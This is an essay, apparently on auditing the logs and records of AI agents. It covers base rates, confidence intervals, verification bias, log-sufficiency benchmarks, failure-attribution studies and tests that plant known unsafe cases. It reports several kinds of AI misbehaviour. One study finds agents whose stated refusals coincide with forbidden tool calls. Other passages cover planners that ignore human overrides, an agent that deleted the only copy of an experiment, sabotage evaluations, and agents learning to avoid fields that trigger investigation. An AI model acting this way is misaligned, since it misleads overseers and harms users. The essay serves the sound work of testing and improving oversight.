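A high likelihood ratio can still leave most alarms false when unsafe runs are rare. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives rough guidelines from the medical literature, in which a ratio above 10 means a "large and often conclusive" increase in the likelihood of disease. But at a base rate of 1%, a ratio of 10 raises the risk to only about 9%, and field B's ratio of 40 leaves 71% of alarms false. The ratio also doesn't show how often a value occurs. A log entry that appears in one unsafe run in 100 and one safe run in 10,000 has a ratio of 100, but an auditor relying on that entry alone would miss 99% of unsafe runs.

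For numerical scores, the likelihood ratio for one exact value differs from the ratio for all values at or above it. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) illustrates this with a hypothetical blood sugar test. Readings of 98 or more are 12 times as common in people with diabetes as in healthy people, but a reading of exactly 98 is only 2.7 times as common. Likewise, if an agent's risk score is just above the alarm threshold, an auditor should be less worried than the ratio for all alarms would imply.

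Auditors can combine fields by multiplying their ratios only if the fields are independent within each group. Among unsafe runs, for example, this means that knowing one field wouldn't help predict the other. If the company logged field B twice under different names, multiplying would give a ratio of 1,600 and a risk of 94%, but the true risk would still be 29%.

The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can be high even when most alarms are false. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and average precision summarises it across thresholds. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives an example in which the AUC is 0.95 but the average precision is 0.32. Some researchers therefore prefer average precision, or the closely related area under the precision-recall curve, when the cases they want to detect are rare.

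*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), by contrast, argues that there are no grounds for calling the AUC misleading, because it and the precision-recall area measure different things. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) refute the claim that the precision-recall area is generally better when one class is rare, and show that it can unduly favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. In an audit, that area might favour a record that works well only in the departments with the most failures. An auditor can mostly avoid the dispute by reporting the AUC alongside the number of true and false alarms at the threshold the company uses.

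The AUC is also a poor guide to whether a record suits a particular budget. In the earlier comparison, the name flag had an AUC of about 0.88 and the stricter flag about 0.70, but the stricter flag's alarms were real about three times as often. And the AUC measures only how consistently unsafe runs score higher than safe ones. If half the unsafe runs were very short, half were very long and every safe run was in between, run length would have an AUC of 0.5 even though it would separate the two groups perfectly.

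Mutual information would detect that pattern, and it works for fields with any number of values. Its main drawback is that it depends on the base rate, as Benish (2020) points out in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*. Field B provides 0.036 bits when 1% of runs are unsafe, but would provide about 0.54 bits if half of them were. A difference in bits between two companies' logs could therefore reflect their failure rates more than the logs themselves. Benish also notes that the measure ignores the value of the outcomes. For example, a field that revealed misspelled greetings could score as highly as one that revealed leaked medical records.

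Estimates of mutual information are also biased upwards, because even useless fields differ slightly between safe and unsafe cases by chance. In a sample like this one, a useless field with two values would appear to provide about 0.00007 bits on average, which is more than field A did. A useless field with 50 values, such as the name of the employee on duty, would appear to remove about 5% of the uncertainty. To check for this, an auditor can randomly shuffle the safe and unsafe labels many times and see how much information the field still appears to provide.

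### How many cases are enough

With only 100 unsafe runs, the auditor can't tell whether field A discriminates. If the true rate of "not approved" were 5% in unsafe runs, the same as in safe ones, a sample of 100 unsafe runs would still contain seven or more "not approved" runs about 23% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 7% and 5%, the auditor would need roughly 1,000 unsafe runs, which at this base rate means labelling 100,000 runs.

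The usual way to express such uncertainty is to report the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this works badly with fewer than a few hundred cases. In their simulations with 100 cases, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a field flags none of the unsafe cases, or all of them, the interval shrinks to nothing, which wrongly suggests certainty. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for an observed proportion p among n cases is

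[ p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no rate, and advises against the popular bootstrap method, which resamples the data, when there are fewer than 100 cases. For field A's seven in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 3.4% to 13.7%. If we treat the 5% rate among safe runs as exact, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.7, so "not approved" might be slight evidence that a run is safe. For field B, the interval runs from 71% to 87%, and 100 unsafe runs are more than enough to show that the flag works.

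All of this assumes that the auditor wants to draw conclusions about other runs. *New Report*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes an AI system's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because they depend on which questions happened to be in the set. Similarly, if the company cares only about these 10,000 runs, the difference between 7% and 5% has no sampling uncertainty. Sampling uncertainty matters when the company uses field A to decide which of next month's runs to investigate.

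The number of cases can also overstate how much evidence there is. If 100 misdirected emails came from ten software faults, ten from each, emails from the same fault would probably look alike in the log. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases from each source and ρ measures how similar cases from the same source are, from 0 (no more similar than cases from different sources) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

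In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much this matters in AI evaluations. A model's score on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across repeated draws when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The estimate of ρ was 0.74 for these templates, but 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. The 100 misdirected emails would be worth about 13 independent ones if ρ were 0.74, and about 75 if it were 0.037. The formula is approximate, and it underestimated the increase in spread by 13% to 21% in Qiu's mathematics tests because it doesn't account for the problems coming from a limited pool.

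If all 100 unsafe runs came from a single fault, no analysis of those runs could show how the field would perform on a different fault. When Qiu's programming tasks all came from one project, intervals made by resampling whole projects never contained the true score. Intervals that drew on data from earlier evaluations were much better. An auditor could likewise use past incidents to estimate how much a field's performance varies from fault to fault.

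The more fields an auditor tests, the more likely it is that a useless one will pass by chance. If 20 useless fields each get an independent test with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The auditor can set a stricter threshold, or use new cases to recheck any field that passes before relying on it.

### What a clean sample allows

Auditors often find no unsafe cases. If each case has a probability p of being unsafe, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so finding no unsafe cases in n is compatible with any rate up to about 3/n at 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30.

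Suppose the auditor checks 300 random runs that field B didn't flag and finds that all of them were safe. The rate of unsafe runs among unflagged runs could still be as high as 1%, which is the base rate, so the auditor can't conclude from this result alone that unflagged runs are safer than average. Ruling out a rate above 0.2% would take about 1,500 runs, all of them safe. The same calculation applies to constant fields. The "policy check" field caught none of its 100 unsafe runs, so its true detection rate could be as high as 3%, which would still be too low to make it useful.

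*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, also applies the rule to subgroups. A company with a clean sample of 3,000 runs has an upper limit of 0.1% overall, but if only 60 of them involved legal documents, its limit for legal documents is 5%.

The rule assumes that the auditor would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero. *Missing data as data* gives the example that we can be more confident a city has had no burglaries if 99% of residents report none than if only 10% do. In the email example, 3,000 runs without a complaint would be much weaker evidence than 3,000 runs checked against the customer database, because many people delete emails meant for someone else.

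### Cheap baselines and blind readers

A field can discriminate and still add nothing to what everyone already knows. Suppose a larger study confirmed that "not approved" really is 1.4 times as common in unsafe runs. Splitting the 10,000 runs by the type of document might show this:

| | Unsafe runs not approved | Safe runs not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Legal letters | 5 of 50 (10%) | 165 of 1,650 (10%) |
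| Bills | 2 of 50 (4%) | 330 of 8,250 (4%) |
| All runs | 7 of 100 (7%) | 495 of 9,900 (5%) |

Within each type of document, "not approved" is equally common in safe and unsafe runs. It seemed to predict misdirected emails only because staff skip approval more often for legal letters, which are also more likely to be misdirected. The type of document alone removes about 5% of the uncertainty, roughly 80 times as much as field A does, and once the auditor knows it, field A adds nothing. Benish gives the general formula for what a second test adds to a first. If T is the task type (here, the type of document), the formula is I(C;R|T) = I(C;(T,R)) − I(C;T), which is the information from both together minus the information from the task type alone.

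Comparing fields is hard with free text, and it also doesn't show whether people can use the record. To test that, the auditor needs readers who don't know how the cases turned out. One group could receive the full records and another only the task types, and both would try to pick out the unsafe runs. The difference in their performance shows how much the record helps in practice. Anwar and colleagues call the equivalent gain for AI monitors "uplift" and measure it in accuracy. For rare failures, detection and false-alarm rates are better measures, because a reader who calls every run safe would still have high accuracy.

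The auditor must also choose what share of the readers' cases are unsafe. A set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs yields more data per hour, but readers who see failures that often may be more alert than staff who see one in 100. If the readers catch far fewer than the 80% of unsafe runs that field B flags, they are missing information that the record contains, and training or a better display might help. If neither the readers nor any analysis of the fields can identify unsafe runs better than the task type alone does, and there were enough cases, the record is probably uninformative about this harm.

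### How such a test can go wrong

Several mistakes could make even field A look useful, and they have close parallels in medicine. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every report on the accuracy of a medical test should include, chosen to help readers judge whether a study might be biased.

One mistake is to let the record influence the labels. An investigator who sees "not approved" in the record may judge the run more harshly, and the label then partly copies the record. In medicine, the STARD list requires studies of diagnostic tests to report whether the people who established each patient's true condition knew the test result, and whether the people reading the test knew the true condition. An audit needs both kinds of blinding, so investigators should label runs without seeing the record, and the people interpreting the record should not know the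 labels.

Labels can also share a system's assumptions even when the people who wrote them never saw its decisions. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes software that allows an AI agent's proposed actions, denies them or sends them to a person for review. The software matched the labels in 98.9% of 60,000 artificial cases, but those labels followed the same rules about evidence and review that it enforces. On 150 separate cases, which two people labelled without seeing the software's decisions, it matched the labels in 80%. In all 30 mismatches, the software sent an action for review that the annotators would have allowed.

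The two sets of cases differ in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole drop. But in 30 of the 150 cases, the developers' provisional labels chose review where the annotators chose permission. If Mohsenzadegan and colleagues had used those provisional labels, they would probably have missed most or all of the errors. They also froze the software's decisions before the annotators began, so nobody could adjust the software to fit the annotators' labels.

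Companies often investigate only the cases that a record flags, which leads to what medical researchers call verification bias. Suppose the company investigates the 502 runs marked "not approved", finds the seven unsafe ones, and assumes that all the other runs were safe. Field A's measured detection rate then rises from 7% to 100%, and its measured likelihood ratio from 1.4 to about 20, because nobody looked for the 93 unsafe runs it missed.

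The remedy is to investigate a random sample of unflagged cases as well, and scale up the results. For field B, the company might investigate all 278 flagged runs and a random 1,000 of the 9,722 unflagged ones. It would expect to find about two unsafe runs in that sample, which implies about 19 among all the unflagged runs and a detection rate of about 80%. This estimate would still be rough, because the Wilson interval for two in 1,000 corresponds to between 5 and 71 unsafe runs among the 9,722, or a detection rate between 53% and 94%.

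A test can also use unsafe cases that are too easy. Suppose that, of the 100 misdirected documents, field B flagged all 60 that were clearly printed but only 20 of the 40 that were poor scans. An auditor who built a test set from only the clear documents would report a detection rate of 100% instead of 80%. Safe cases can be too easy as well, for example if the auditor leaves out customers with several accounts, who cause false alarms. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that comparing patients only with healthy people can misrepresent how a test will perform in the clinic. In their list, they ask for the severity of disease among the patients who have it and the other conditions present among those who don't.

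Finally, staff may fill in or change a field after they know the outcome. Suppose managers withdraw approval from 50 misdirected emails after customers complain. "Not approved" now appears in 57% of unsafe runs and still in 5% of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 11.4. The changed field might help someone investigating old cases, but not a clerk deciding whether to send the next email, because the field would not have changed yet. The auditor should use the record as it stood when the decision was made, which is possible if the log preserves earlier versions. The STARD list covers a similar problem with an item on how much time passed between the test and the diagnosis, and whether patients received any treatment in between.

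### Repeating the test, and the standards for reporting it

A good result may not last. Bossuyt and colleagues say it is well established that a test's detection and false-alarm rates vary with the setting and the patients. Field B would get worse if more customers sent in scanned documents. Even if its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the share of its alarms that were real would drop from 29% to about 4% if unsafe runs fell from 1% to 0.1% of all runs.

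The later cases should also come from different sources than the earlier ones. Qiu first split mathematics problems into two sets by template, then found that 28 to 37 of the original questions behind the templates were in both sets. Correcting this barely changed the main results, but a field tuned to one software fault could look excellent on later emails affected by the same fault.

Newer medical standards address some of these issues. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items to the STARD list, including some on how researchers assembled their data and evaluated the AI system. QUADAS-3, published in February 2026, is a tool for judging the quality of completed studies. According to the University of Bristol, it assesses the risk of bias in four areas: the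 participants, the test, the condition the test is meant to detect, and the analysis. Before examining any study, its users describe the ideal trial for their question, which would also be a good way to begin an audit of AI records.

These standards are for medical research, so an auditor would have to adapt them. An employee or an AI agent that knows which field triggers an investigation may learn to avoid triggering it, whereas a patient's disease doesn't usually depend on what the test looks for. Checklists also have a limited effect on practice. Bossuyt and colleagues report that studies of medical tests included only about 1.4 more of the recommended items, on average, after the first version of STARD appeared in 2003.

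## Experiments that remove or corrupt parts of a record

An auditor can test how people or software use a record by taking one known to be complete, deleting or contradicting one part, and seeing whether they still accept it. Suppose the email company deletes the recipient's address from a log entry. If its compliance software still rates the entry as sufficient for investigating a misdirected email, the software can't have been relying on the address.

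An auditor who removes or corrupts part of a record knows exactly what changed, so nobody has to label the cases by hand. The original and damaged versions are otherwise identical, so any change in the verdict must come from the damage. But such a test usually measures whether a check detects damage, not whether the record can be used to distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones.

### Checks that ask only whether a record exists

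*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) used this design on 64 synthetic records of decisions by AI agents. The eight kinds of record include reasoning logs, signed chains of delegation, and logs from firewalls that screen an agent's actions. Each record has to contain the answers to questions about one decision, such as who acted, on whose authority, and under which policy. A check overclaims if it rates a record as sufficient when information needed for an answer is missing, partial or contradictory.

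Each of the eight conditions has eight cases. One condition leaves the records complete and the other seven damage them, so 8 records are sufficient and 56 are not. Three of the checks test only whether something exists: a trace (a log of the steps behind the decision), a record that fits a recognised template (a schema), or an entry in a signed or hash-chained ledger. The table gives the number of overclaims in each group of eight.

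| Condition | Trace exists | Schema exists | Ledger entry exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No evidence of who authorised the action | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| No policy | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| No model version or similar context | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Contradictory identities | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Some links between events missing | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Only the final action or incident kept | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Only documents written afterwards kept | 0 | 8 | 0 |
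| Total | 48 | 48 | 32 |

The trace check therefore accepts all 8 sufficient records and 48 of the 56 insufficient ones, or 86%. A trace is only about 1.17 times as common among sufficient records as among insufficient ones, so finding one raises the chance that a record is sufficient from 12.5% to 14.3%. The ledger check does a little better, with a ratio of 1.75, and raises the chance to 20%. A company that required a trace, a schema and a ledger entry together would still overclaim on 24 cases, because none of the three checks detects a missing authorisation, a missing policy or a contradictory identity.

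Two stricter checks made no mistakes on these 64 cases. One is a checklist that requires a model card or similar document, an audit trail, a graph of where information came from, and a compliance package. The other applies the rules of the record's own format, for instance by verifying the signatures in a chain of delegation. Solozobov describes these checks as avoiding overclaims by making far fewer claims of sufficiency, but they also accepted every sufficient record. The paper argues that a well-formed record can lack the policy behind a decision, but no case in the benchmark led the format checks to accept such a record.

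The headline overclaim rate of 75% for traces and schemas depends on the share of records that were insufficient. That share was 87.5%, so a check that accepted every record would have an overclaim rate of 87.5%. If half the records had been complete, the trace check's rate would have been about 43%.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of cases, 64, suggests. One independent researcher designed the cases, the damage and the rules that produced the labels. The paper reports perfect agreement between two sets of labels, but both came from the same rules, so the agreement shows only that the software applies those rules consistently. The three simple checks gave the same verdict in all eight cases of each condition, so seven of the eight add almost no information. The benchmark also has only eight sufficient records, too few to estimate reliably how often a strict check would reject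 good records in practice.

Solozobov also built a scorer that judges each property of a record separately. It made no overclaims about whole records, but only 288 of its 512 property judgements (56%) were right. On the question of who performed the action, it was right in 48 of 64 cases, the same number that a scorer that always answered "sufficient" would get.

Most importantly, the labels describe whether a record is sufficient, not whether the decision was safe, so a thorough record of an agent wiping a customer's files would count as sufficient. The ratio of 1.17 is therefore evidence that having a trace is a poor reason to think an investigator could reconstruct a decision, but it doesn't show whether traces of unsafe decisions differ from traces of safe ones.

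### Perfect scores for safeguards that do not exist

Scores meant to measure a safeguard can be tested in the same way, because a system without the safeguard should score badly. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared four simulated planners for household robots in 125 scenarios. Only one planner had an explicit governance layer, which checked permissions, detected changes in conditions and kept a log.

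In 25 of the scenarios, a human supervisor tried to stop or redirect the robot during a task. The four planners scored as follows:

| Planner | Overrides detected | Overrides obeyed | Response delay (lower is better) | Override integrity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the most feasible action | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Considers only task success | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Writes code to control the robot | 56% | 40% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
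| Has a governance layer | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The integrity score is useless here because every planner has the same one. The delay score is misleading because the two planners that ignored every instruction got the best possible result. They never responded, so the benchmark recorded their delay as zero. Measuring delay only for detected overrides, and reporting it next to the detection rate, would avoid this.

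Another metric measures how often a planner gets around a blocked action. In the pilot experiment it was zero for every planner, which could have meant that they all complied with the restrictions or that the scenarios offered no way around them. In the current version it is 0.92 for two planners and zero for the other two. Qin and colleagues attribute the change to adding the planner that writes code. But the planner that considers only task success, which was already in the pilot, also scores 0.92, so the scenarios or the scoring probably changed too.

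Scores for recovering from failures ranged only from 0.997 to 1.000, and the planner with the governance layer scored lowest. The researchers attribute this to the scenarios being too easy, since a robot that blindly retried a failed action rarely broke a rule by doing so. Harder scenarios might make the recovery score informative. The integrity score looks less promising, because planners that can't detect an override get full marks by design.

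### A simulation with its answer built in

*Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (Lim, 2026) reports how logging affected the diagnosis of failures in 1.35 million simulated payment disputes handled by an AI agent. The rate of successful diagnosis after a failure was 0% with no logs of the agent's inputs and outputs, 37% with partial logs, and 79% with complete logs.

However, this simulation had no investigators diagnosing failures. The software counts a failure as diagnosable if the company's access to the system provides enough evidence to reconstruct what happened, and it treats complete logs as providing more evidence than none. Lim says this is "evidence-based" and not hard-coded for each level of access. But the level of access determines the evidence, so the order of the three figures follows almost directly from the scoring rule. An exact zero across so many failures is also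 more consistent with a rule than with investigators, who would sometimes guess correctly.

The sizes of the differences depend on which combinations of access conditions the simulation includes. It varies seven aspects of a company's access, and Lim selected 20 of the 972 possible combinations. Comparing averages across these 20 doesn't isolate the effect of logs, because the combinations also differ in other ways. For example, diagnosis succeeded 5% of the time when the AI supplier could change the model without notice, and more than 99% of the time when the model version was fixed. If the combinations with complete logs also tended to have fixed versions, some of the apparent benefit of logs would come from the fixed versions.

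Lim presents the simulation as a way to make the framework measurable and says it is not evidence about real payment systems. It is useful as a precise statement of what Lim expects logs to do. To test whether logs meet that expectation, researchers have to give damaged logs to readers who can fail to interpret them correctly.

### What readers lose when parts of a log are missing

Zhu and Pu (2026) ran such an experiment in *TelemetrySuffBench*, with five AI models as the readers. They generated 312 runs of a simulated agent system, 216 of them with a planted fault. In a faulty run, one component selects a reference that is valid but wrong for the task. Several steps later, another component looks up the reference, and the system updates the wrong record. For example, an agent that should update order 41 might select a label pointing to order 14. The update itself succeeds, and only a final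 check reveals the mistake.

The models had to determine whether a run had failed and which step introduced the fault, a task known as failure attribution. With the full log, they detected nearly every failure and identified the right step in 34% to 97% of faulty runs, depending on the model. Zhu and Pu then cut the same logs down to the fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry or OpenInference, two widely used conventions for recording what software does. The models still detected failures almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines the share of failures detected and the share of alarms that are real) of at least 99.5%, but none identified the right step in more than 0.5% of faulty runs.

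The reduced logs still contained the status of the final check, so detecting a failure may have required little more than reading that status. The result also doesn't show that the two conventions are inadequate, because the researchers kept only the generic fields and a company can record more.

They also removed one type of information at a time. When they removed the content of decisions, meaning which reference a component had selected, all five models scored zero. The faulty runs came in pairs that differed only in where the fault began, and this deletion made the two logs in each pair identical. No reader could then be right about more than half of the runs, by Alglave and Cousot's argument. The models scored below that limit because they nearly always attributed the fault to the later step that looked up the reference.

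Removing the information that links references to records reduced accuracy to between 9% and 66%. Removing tool inputs, outputs and state changes left accuracy between 81% and 100%, and four of the five models did at least as well without these fields. This fits Janssen's criterion that a record must show the relation an answer depends on. It also suggests that extra detail about a fault's consequences can distract a reader from its origin.

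As part of the experiment, Zhu and Pu tested for overclaiming by giving the models logs that were identical for two different causes and telling them to answer "insufficient evidence" if the log didn't identify a single cause. No model named a cause when the log was sparse. When the log contained a lot of detail that didn't help distinguish the causes, Claude Opus 5 named one in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case.

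Asking the models to first rule out alternative causes reduced the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol to 14%. But the model then declined to answer 34% of the answerable questions, up from 24%. The request made no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max. An auditor could run this test on an AI reader before trusting its explanations, since the test only requires pairs of cases with identical logs.

Agents can also blame the damaged logs themselves. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) studies agents that write lessons for themselves based on past runs. In one set of runs with mutilated records, the agent showed signs of blaming unreliable output in 119 of 150 cases, compared with 20 of 150 when the records were intact. It was reasonable to notice that the output was unreliable, but the method still required a cause, and the resulting lessons were about whether logs could be trusted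 instead of the mistake in the task.

### Finding the cause of real failures

Real faults have proved harder to find than planted ones. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. People labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. *TRAIL* (2025) added a more detailed classification of errors in agents' logs, emphasising planning and execution.

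Simple methods still score low on Who&When. *DeFA* (2026) reports that when a model read the log one step at a time, it identified the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases, depending on the model, and came within three steps in about 60%. Being within three steps may be good enough for debugging software, but it is less useful for deciding which agent or company was responsible.

Some of these failures may be impossible to attribute from the log provided, because Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. If an agent searches for the wrong year, for example, the log may not show whether it misread its instructions or followed them exactly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures using such logs.

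They therefore collected 220 new failures with complete logs and removed parts of the logs. With the complete logs, their AI investigator found the right step 30% of the time and the right agent 66% of the time. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 17% and 54%. The investigator also had the correct answer to the original task, which might not be available in a real investigation. Without that answer, its step accuracy on complete logs was 26%. Letting it rerun the system from suspicious steps raised step accuracy only from 30% to 33%.

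Zhu and Pu tested their five models on 218 of the same failures. With full logs, the models named the right step in 10% to 24% of cases, and with the content removed they named it in none. Deleting content therefore reduces accuracy outside the synthetic runs too. But even complete logs were not enough for the models to find the right step in most real failures, although all but one of the models had named it in at least 85% of the synthetic runs.

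In the largest of these studies, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs of longer tasks in software engineering, computer use and science. They asked six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to find the first mistake. The best result was 27% for software engineering and 32% for computer use. The models were better at judging whether a run had failed at all, but each was biased towards either flagging good runs or missing bad ones. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures may be out of date.

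Rahman and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on the human labels, and it located mistakes better than the six much larger models, so the low scores don't mean that the information was absent. The trained model also worked on scientific tasks, which weren't in its training data. The format of the log also matters. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes turning the logs of one part of Who&When into graphs of how events influenced each other, which a model could explore while checking the original text. This increased step accuracy from 46% to 55% with the same underlying model.

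People seem to agree fairly well about where a run went wrong. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, Rahman and colleagues report 0.73 for the location of the first mistake, and Chen and colleagues report 0.64 for the responsible step. Both scores come from annotators who were building a dataset, and a busy investigator might do worse.

The studies also define the cause of a failure differently. Rahman and colleagues look for the first wrong decision, judged by what the agent knew at the time. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, the cause is the invention under Rahman's definition and the failed check under Chen's. A model can therefore lose marks for a defensible answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent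 Systems* (2026) combines several perspectives on each failure, which seems sensible when more than one step contributed.

Most of these datasets contain only failed runs, so they can't show whether a log separates safe runs from unsafe ones. Failing a task is also different from doing harm. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The agent then finished its task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. A company that kept only the "solved" field couldn't distinguish this run from a harmless one.

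### High scores that come from shortcuts

Because labelling real failures is slow, some researchers plant errors instead. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some step and then injecting a failure. This method produces the correct label automatically, but the injection can leave traces that a real error would not.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) looked for such traces. In 311 runs from one agent system, a simple classifier that read each step in isolation found the planted error every time. It couldn't compare steps, as a person would to notice that an agent had declared a book ready before finding it. GPT-4.1, reading whole runs, was right 59% of the time. The agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error, so an even simpler rule, which picked the last step with written reasoning, was right in all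 but one run.

Models trained on these labels also scored nearly 100%. When the researchers left the error unchanged but added plausible reasoning after it, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while two of the untrained models lost 4 and 9. An evaluator who saw only the original scores would have chosen the wrong model for real work.

A second dataset mixes planted errors with natural ones. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only the words of the current step both scored 50.3% overall. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on the planted errors (66% against 48%) and worse on the natural ones (20% against 55%). The type of task may explain part of this reversal, because all the failures in coding tasks were planted, while most of those in what the dataset calls agentic tasks were natural. Still, Xu and Gao make a good case for reporting planted and natural errors separately,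 and for checking how well a reader does with only a fragment of the log.

### Proof drills

Companies can also test their records on ordinary cases, without planting or deleting anything. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas in The Regulatory Review, proposes that a team regularly reconstruct one recent case from records within a time limit. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work.

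The team has to produce a file with four parts. The first is a timestamped account of the input, the output, any human edits and the action taken. The second identifies the system version, instructions and settings in use. The third lists the information that shaped the outcome and its sources. The fourth records who was responsible for review, what they checked and what changed afterwards. If the team can't produce the file, Bouzoukas treats this as a weakness to fix and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing.

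A drill like this is a good test of completeness. It can reveal that nobody stored the model version, or that the only person who can read the logs has left the company. But one drill is weak evidence about the other cases, because a company that could reconstruct only half of its cases would still pass half the time. If it passed 20 drills on randomly chosen cases, it could be fairly confident that it could reconstruct at least about 86% of them all. The cases have to be chosen at random or by the regulator, because a company that picks its own will probably pick well-documented ones.

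Passing the drill doesn't show that the records can tell safe cases from unsafe ones. The email company could reconstruct one of its misdirected emails in full, including the "policy check" field marked "passed", and produce an equally good file for an email that went to the right customer. The drill would not require anyone to compare the two.

With a small change, the drill would test both. The company could prepare files for ten pairs of cases, each containing one email it knew to be misdirected and one correctly addressed email of the same type. The files would have to show the records as they stood before the company discovered the errors. A reviewer who didn't know which email was which would then try to pick the misdirected one in each pair. A reviewer who was only guessing would get nine or more right about 1% of the time.

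## Experiments with known unsafe cases

The most direct way to test a record, or the person or software that reads it, is to mix in cases that the auditor already knows are unsafe. Because the auditor knows the ground truth beforehand, they can calculate the detection and false-alarm rates by counting.

Suppose the email company deliberately emails 50 documents to the wrong addresses, all test accounts it controls. It mixes the log entries for these emails with entries for 500 emails it knows went to the right customers. If a reviewer flags 30 of the 50 misdirected emails and 25 of the 500 correct ones, the detection rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The company also learns which misdirected emails the reviewer missed, whereas in ordinary work a missed email looks like any other unflagged one. Researchers can test human reviewers similarly by deliberately giving them wrong advice.

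Without planted unsafe cases, an auditor may be unable to test whether a grader misses real ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave four AI models simulated research tasks at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage the work. An AI grader flagged some runs for sabotage, but people reviewed a subset of these and found only false alarms. The researchers confirmed no sabotage in any run, which they say made the grader hard to tune. They could see its false alarms, but had no real sabotage on which to test whether it would miss any.

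A few planted unsafe cases can be enough to show that a reviewer is bad. If a reviewer misses all of ten planted cases, we can be 95% confident that their detection rate for cases of that kind is below about 26%. Showing that a reviewer is good also requires safe cases, so that the auditor can count false alarms.

### Refusals and forbidden actions

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira tested in February 2026 whether agents' stated refusals match what the agents do. For example, if an agent's log contains the message "I can't share patient records", an auditor might take this as evidence that the agent left the records alone.

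The researchers gave six models simulated tools in six domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and infrastructure. Each domain had seven scenarios with a forbidden request, made for example by impersonating a senior official or inventing an emergency, and two with legitimate requests. The models' instructions also varied: they were neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. This produced 17,420 usable runs. Fixed rules determined whether a model had attempted a forbidden tool call, so the label didn't depend on what the model wrote. A run counted as a refusal if the final message contained refusal wording and none of the personal data planted in the tools.

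Under the instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Whether a refusal is informative depends on how this figure compares with the rate of forbidden calls across all runs. The table compares the two for four models under the same instructions. The likelihood ratios follow from the published rates, and a ratio below 1 means that forbidden calls were less common in runs with a refusal than across all runs.

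| Model | Forbidden call, all runs | Forbidden call, runs with a refusal | Likelihood ratio of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 7% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76% | 34% | 0.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 85% | 53% | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 79% | 0.7 |

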